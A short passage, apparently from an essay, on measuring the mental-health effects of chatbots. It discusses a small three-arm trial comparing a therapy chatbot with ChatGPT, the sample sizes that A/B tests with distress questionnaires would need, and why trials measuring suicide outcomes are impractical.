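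These results don't carry over to general chatbots, which people use for many purposes. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned one group to a therapy chatbot, one to ChatGPT and one to neither, a design that could allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of chatbot. However, with 185 people in three groups, such a trial can reliably detect only fairly large differences.

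A company with millions of users could get much better evidence by adding a short, validated questionnaire on loneliness or distress to an A/B test of a new version. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power, it would need answers from about 1,570 people in each group, and fewer if it also surveyed them beforehand. It would have to follow them for weeks, and people in distress may be the least likely to answer.

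Such a test is not feasible for the most serious outcomes, such as suicide. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, detecting a 10% reduction would require following about 17 million users in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI does not generally learn which of them have died. It would also have to withhold a version it believed to be safer from half the users in the test for that year.
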